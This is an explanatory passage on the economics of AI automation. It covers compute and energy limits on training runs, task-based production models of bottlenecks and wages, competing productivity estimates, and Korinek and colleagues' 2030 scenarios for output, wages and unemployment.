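Spending on AI computing can't grow at its recent pace forever. *GATE* puts it at about $200 billion a year at the start of the simulation, or 0.2% of world output. Raising that share to 5% would increase spending only 25-fold. After that, unless the economy grew much faster, most further growth in effective compute would have to come from better chips and algorithms. At the model's starting rates, these increase effective compute about 2.7-fold a year, so closing a 10,000-fold gap would take more than nine years. The AI Futures Project gives slower growth in computing and research staff as one reason its forecasts have a long tail of late dates.

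New chip factories take about two years to build, and they need specialised machines and materials that are also slow to produce. *GATE* therefore assumes that the cost of adding computing power rises steeply when companies try to expand quickly. Part of a larger budget would then go to higher prices instead of more chips.

Electricity is a further constraint, so full automation at the central estimate requires much more efficient chips as well as more of them. That estimate is 10^36.5 effective operations. Even if algorithms become 10,000 times as efficient as in 2025, the model's default ceiling, the training run would require 10^32.5 actual operations. Running it on Nvidia's H100 chips, which draw about 700 watts each, would use over 40% of the energy the world consumes in a year. According to *GATE*, chips of the current type could eventually become about 200 times as efficient as the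 H100, which would cut this to around 0.2%.

A training run of that size may also be too large to spread across many chips. *GATE* cites research suggesting that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training beyond 10^28 to 10^31 operations. Using more computing power for each task could reduce the required run to within this range, but would bring the higher running costs described above.

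Experiments take time as well as money. If a research project takes two weeks to plan and program and two weeks to train a model, infinitely fast AI researchers would only halve its length. They could run many projects at once, but some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* applies this concern to the simple feedback model, in which more AI researchers always mean faster progress.

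### The computing needed for the last tasks

Nobody has measured how much computing it takes to automate the last tasks, and estimates based on the brain and evolution differ by a factor of 100 million. The brain may also be a poor guide because some tasks might depend on data that no company has collected. In Epoch AI's trial of handing over its own work, Anson Ho noted that people often discover the obstacles in a job only when they reach them. A model that represents a job as a known list of tasks will therefore tend to give dates that are too early.

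The modellers accept that the figure is very uncertain. *GATE* lets users change it and can simulate investors who invest more cautiously because they don't know whether automation will stall before reaching every task. It defends the general approach by arguing that few other factors predict AI performance as well as computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The AI Futures Project now relies mainly on coding uplift, which researchers can at least try to measure. That helps with programming, but no similar record exists for most other occupations.

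Rapid growth also reduces the effect of mistakes on the date. At tenfold growth a year, underestimating the requirement by a factor of 100 makes the predicted date only two years too early. At 2.7-fold growth, the same mistake makes it nearly five years too early, and growth is likely to be slower by the time only the last tasks remain.

A date for half of all tasks is less sensitive to this problem, because machines would reach that point with far less computing power. But that date depends on how automation rises between the first tasks and the last, and *GATE* describes the evidence for its estimate of that gap as weak.

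## What the tasks left to people do to output and wages

Even if machines could do most tasks, nearly everyone might still be employed, because people can move to the tasks that machines can't do. Output might also grow far less than you would expect from the machines' speed, because the tasks left to people limit total production. Both effects depend heavily on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another.

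### Output as a combination of tasks

Economists often model this with a task-based production function. If all tasks are equally important, output Y is

Y = (average of yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here yᵢ is the amount of task i that workers and machines get done, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At σ = 0.5, the formula simplifies to

Y = 1 ÷ (average of 1/yᵢ)

Average speed works the same way. A driver who covers half a route at 50 km/h and the other half instantly averages only 100 km/h.

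Each task goes to whichever of labour and capital does it more cheaply. A machine gets the task if

r ÷ k < w ÷ l

where r is the hourly cost of the machine, k is how much of the task it does in an hour, w is the hourly wage and l is how much a worker does in an hour. If a worker earns $30 and processes six forms an hour, each form costs $5. A machine that costs $8 an hour and processes two forms does them for $4 each, so it gets the work despite being slower. If the wage fell to $20, a form would cost $3.33 and the worker would get the task back.

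### Bottlenecks

Suppose ten workers do ten equally weighted tasks, one each, and then five of the tasks become free. The workers move to the other five and do twice as much of each. At σ = 0.5, the free tasks add nothing to the average of 1/yᵢ, and each of the others adds half as much as before. The average falls to a quarter, so output rises fourfold. If tasks cannot substitute for one another at all (σ = 0), the scarcest task limits output, which only doubles.

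In general, if a share β of tasks becomes free and labour moves to the rest, output is multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − β))^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

| σ | Half of tasks free | 90% of tasks free |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.75 | 16 times | 10,000 times |

All ten workers still have jobs in every row. Tasks that machines do for free earn nobody any income, so wages rise as much as output. Real machines cost money, and laid-off accountants can't all become electricians, so actual gains would be smaller and less evenly shared.

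Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) calls the remaining tasks "weak links". The idea is also known as the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. The user still has to decide what to calculate and what to do with the answer.

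Weak links also explain Baumol's cost disease. When productivity rises in some industries, employers elsewhere have to raise wages to keep their staff, so work that hasn't become more productive gets more expensive. A string quartet takes as many musician-hours to perform as it did 200 years ago, but musicians' wages have risen. If σ is below 1, spending shifts towards the tasks that machines can't do. In the example where 90% of tasks are free, all spending goes to the other 10%.

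Computers fit this pattern. Jones and Tonetti report that the share of US business income paid to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. Computer prices fell faster than use grew, as expected when σ is below 1.

The same paper calculates how much output would rise if AI did some work with infinite productivity and nothing else changed. If that work now accounts for a share s of income, output is multiplied by

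(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2% at σ = 0.5 and by less than 1% at σ = 0.3. If all cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP, making it free would raise output by 50% at σ = 0.5 and 19% at σ = 0.3.

The exponent is smaller than in the earlier formula because the displaced workers don't move into other work. If people in cognitive jobs, who earn half of all pay in this example, took up physical work and were as productive there as the people already doing it, the gain would rise from 19% to about 48% at σ = 0.3. The small figures therefore apply to an economy where half the labour has not yet moved to new work.

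The value of σ is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3, citing studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which mostly give values between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat those values as an upper limit on σ because part of the substitution between capital and labour comes from machines taking over new tasks. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 and note that some estimates based on occupations exceed 1. All of these estimates come from economies where people still did most of the work that AI might take over.

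### One formula, two very different gains

For small changes, σ hardly matters. The gain in total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, is approximately the saving on each task multiplied by the task's share of spending:

TFP gain = share of tasks exposed × share of those worth automating × saving per task × labour share

In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu used this formula to predict a gain of 0.66% over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used it the same year and got 6.8%. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their inputs. The last column below shows what Acemoglu's result would be if only that row's input were changed to Aghion and Bunel's value.

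| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Acemoglu's gain with this input changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Exposed tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| Saving per task | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.7% |

The share of exposed tasks makes the most difference, followed by the share worth automating. No single disagreement is larger than threefold, but together they multiply to about tenfold.

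Acemoglu's 23% comes from the study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues and, for the reasons given earlier, is probably too low for general-purpose models. Aghion and Bunel's 60% is probably too high, because a task can count as exposed even if AI only speeds it up. The ten-year period also doesn't follow from the formula. If firms adopted AI in five years at the same rate of profit, the yearly gain would double.

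### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues, in a paper for the Anthropic Institute, build a fuller model on the same foundation. They divide jobs into cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62% of US workers, and all others, which AI does not affect directly. They set out three scenarios without assigning probabilities.

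| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect, weighted by pay | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people or firms use AI for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where they use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

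The third row is the product of the first two. For mid-2026, the paper estimates that AI can affect 14% of tasks and that people use it for 10% of those, or 1.4% of all work. The extreme scenario therefore requires this share to grow roughly 21-fold in three and a half years. Even then, AI would do less than a third of all work.

| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
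| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Yearly GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

GDP rises more than productivity because AI also attracts investment. In the substantial scenario, total factor productivity is only 3.1% higher, and most of the rest of the GDP gain comes from 13.8% more capital. The simple formula gives a similar productivity gain of 3.2% (0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 × 0.60, where 0.45 is the productivity gain on a logarithmic scale).

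In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, but the labour share falls from about 60% to 45%. Workers' total income is therefore almost unchanged (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60), and the owners of capital receive almost all of the extra output. Total pay in cognitive occupations falls by 31%, while total pay in other occupations rises by nearly the same sum. The average wage still rises by 9.7% because fewer people are working.

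A falling labour share can therefore coexist with rising wages, because

average wage = output per worker × labour share

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the fall in the labour share accounted for 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. They argue that the share is still above the level that would maximise wages in all 12 countries they studied, so more automation should raise average pay. But cognitive workers in the extreme scenario would be worse off even though the average rises.

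Whether wages rise also depends on how much cheaper AI is than the workers it replaces. When a machine takes over a task, all the pay for that task goes to the machine's owner, even if the machine is only 1% cheaper than the worker. Widespread automation with small savings therefore shifts a lot of income from workers to machine owners and adds little output to make up for it. Economists call this "so-so automation".

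Wages also depend on how easily the supply of capital can expand. If investors can provide all the data centers and other equipment firms want without the price of capital rising, the average wage in the extreme scenario is 30% higher than without AI. If capital is hard to expand, the average wage is 9% lower than without AI. Korinek and colleagues assume that supply can expand fairly easily, partly because companies can build computing capacity within a year or two. A long shortage of chips or electricity would make their wage figures too optimistic.

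Restoring cognitive workers' income in the extreme scenario would take transfers of about 9% of GDP, which Korinek and colleagues call unprecedented as a response to technological change. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, considers this too pessimistic. As accountants retire, young people can choose nursing instead of accounting, so some of the adjustment can happen without anyone losing a job. Tabarrok concedes that this would help little by 2030, when unemployment peaks in the extreme scenario.

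### What the public's answers imply

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. They asked when AI will be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, how much people will use it, how much time it will save, whether it will work alone, and how long displaced workers will need to find a job in a new occupation.

About 24% thought AI could already build and maintain a working software product. 52% expected that by 2030 it would be able to run a small online business with no employees, and 39% expected it to make a Nobel-level discovery by then. Another 40% thought AI would never make one.

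The median respondent expected AI to handle six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40% of the work it could do. When the researchers put respondents' answers into the model, the median result was very close to the substantial scenario, with unemployment of 4.6% and GDP 8.6% higher than without AI.

This is weaker evidence of what the public expects than it appears. Respondents did not forecast GDP or unemployment, and only 3,259 of them gave answers the model could use to all five questions. The researchers used values from the substantial scenario for everything the survey didn't ask about, such as how many new tasks AI creates. The answers also varied widely. About 30% of people expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49% expected it to at least halve the time.

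### Robots and other omissions

The scenarios' most important omission is robots. In the model, electricians, cleaners and drivers face no competition from machines, and they earn 34% more in the extreme scenario because their work has become comparatively scarce. Displaced office workers can also look for jobs in these occupations. If robots could do much of this work, wages for it would rise less and fewer displaced workers would find jobs in it. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they leave out robots. Robots have progressed slowly, as described earlier, so the omission is reasonable for 2030 but not for a forecast of when machines will do most tasks.

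The model also leaves out recessions. If people who lose their jobs spend less, other firms may lay off workers too, and unemployment could exceed 11.9%. But Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some outside reviewers doubted whether occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. In radiology, for example, demand grew along with automation. Some reviewers also saw the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated effects already visible.

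The model's 60% labour share is a conventional round figure, so comparing it with actual data requires care. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* reports that the US share fell to a record low of 53% in the second quarter of 2026. That figure is based on a different measure, so the gap doesn't mean that the economy is already halfway to the extreme scenario.

### Whether new tasks will appear

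Technology has often created work for people, such as web development, as well as removing it. In research cited by Korinek and colleagues, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones in the US from 1947 to 1987. From then until 2017, new tasks appeared about half as fast as automation removed old ones.

The number of new tasks is an assumption in the three scenarios, ranging from one for every two automated tasks to none. If capital were available at an unchanged price, the labour share in the extreme scenario would be 49%. By the paper's formula, adding one new task for every two automated would raise it to 57%.

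Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that if people keep moving to new and more complex work, extrapolating the rate at which machines master today's O*NET tasks will make full automation seem closer than it is.

But they also explain why the historical pattern might end. People have a limited set of mental and physical abilities, and any new task for people has to draw on them. Once machines have all those abilities, they can do the new tasks too. A tractor could not do the office jobs that farm workers' children took, whereas a sufficiently general AI could learn a new occupation as soon as it appeared. The historical evidence is therefore a reasonable guide while AI still lacks important human abilities, but a poor one once HLMI exists.

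Even then, people might keep some work because customers prefer them or they have a comparative advantage in it. Trammell and Korinek note that people still spend money on horses and sailboats long after engines replaced them for most purposes. This suggests that demand for human work might not disappear, but it doesn't show that the remaining demand would support billions of people.

### The last tasks and wages

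Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, describe wages as the result of a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. An invented economy with 50 workers shows how it works. Workers and machines are equally productive at any task that machines can do, and σ is 0.5. If machines can do a share b of tasks, L is the number of workers and K the number of machines, output is

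Y = 1 ÷ (b² ÷ K + (1 − b)² ÷ L)

as long as there are enough machines to do all the tasks they are able to do. Otherwise, workers do some of those tasks too, and output is simply K + L. The wage is the output that one more worker would add.

| Machines | Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 50 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 100 | 40% | 114 | 1.86 | 82% |
| 100 | 67% or more | 150 | 1.00 | 33% |
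| 1,000 | 90% | 990 | 3.92 | 20% |
| 1,000 | All | 1,050 | 1.00 | 5% |

With 100 machines, automation first nearly doubles the wage, because machines take over some tasks and make the remaining human ones more valuable. As machines become able to do more tasks, workers crowd into those that are left, and the wage falls. Once machines can do two-thirds of tasks, being able to do more makes no difference, because all 100 are already in use.

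With 1,000 machines, the wage is almost four when 90% of tasks are automated. Automating the last tenth raises output by only 6% but cuts the wage by three-quarters, because machines can then compete with workers at every task. Wages could therefore be at a record high when machines can do most tasks and collapse once they can do all of them.

The size of the collapse depends on the assumption that a worker is worth exactly one machine. Trammell and Korinek caution that the wage under full automation can't be inferred from existing data. Technology that makes workers more productive could keep raising the wage, while better robots could lower it by drawing capital away from the equipment people use.

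### Growth under full automation

Today, giving the same workforce more and more machines brings smaller and smaller gains, because somebody has to operate them. If machines can do all the work, including building more machines, that limit disappears. The number of machines then grows at a yearly rate of

share of output reinvested × output per machine − share of machines that wear out

Suppose machines worth $100 produce $30 of output a year. Half of that output goes into new machines, and 5% of the machines wear out each year. The stock of machines then grows by 10% a year (0.5 × 30% − 5%), even if technology doesn't improve. If better technology doubles the machines' output, growth rises to 25%. If technology keeps improving, the growth rate keeps rising, which is the explosive growth described earlier. Trammell and Korinek find that this result holds under a wide range of assumptions,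 and that the labour share falls towards zero.

Some researchers instead define explosive growth by a fixed threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, set it at roughly ten times today's growth rate and cite an earlier definition of more than 30% a year.

Automating research alone might not raise long-run growth much. In a standard model that Trammell and Korinek review, ideas get harder to find so quickly that automating research raises long-run growth only from one third of the population growth rate to one half. But it could bring a long burst of progress first. They estimate that if AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about ten million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers.

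Land and natural resources would slow growth but not necessarily by much. If the fixed resource earns a constant share of income, long-run growth equals

growth in technology ÷ income share of fixed resources

Output would grow by 20% a year if technology improved by 1% a year and land earned 5% of income. Today both land and labour are hard to expand and together earn about two-thirds of income, so the same progress produces growth of only 1.5%. If land could not be replaced at all, growth would eventually stop. Trammell and Korinek think that limit is far off, because natural resources earn less than 5% of income and human energy use is less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the earth.

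The main reason for doubt is that it may be very hard to get machines to do all the work. Jones and Tonetti simulate growth under two assumptions about how quickly machines improve. If they improve as they have across US business since 1950, growth rises only to about 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income in the model becomes infinite before 2060. But if people must always do some essential tasks, income never becomes infinite under either assumption. Growth eventually falls towards the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which is 0.5% a year in the simulation.

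Jones and Tonetti's historical measurements are less solid than the precise dates suggest. They asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in each decade, and describe the results as preliminary. Halving ChatGPT's estimates of the pace of automation reduces machines' apparent advantage over people in annual productivity growth from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement about growth to weak links: economists expect a few hard-to-automate tasks to limit growth, while many AI researchers expect AI to master those tasks too. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) takes the second view, arguing that weak links matter less if AI is general. It reports that a later version of Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario reaches 13% growth by 2040, but predicts at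 least 30% by then because it expects automation to come sooner.

The objection is strongest for office work, where a company can use a general model on whatever is causing delays. It is weaker for physical work, where removing a bottleneck may require robots that don't exist yet and factories to build them. Erdil and Besiroglu add that regulation could prevent explosive growth by restricting how companies develop and use AI. In Jones and Tonetti's model, rules requiring a person for even a few essential tasks would have the same effect as tasks that machines could never learn.
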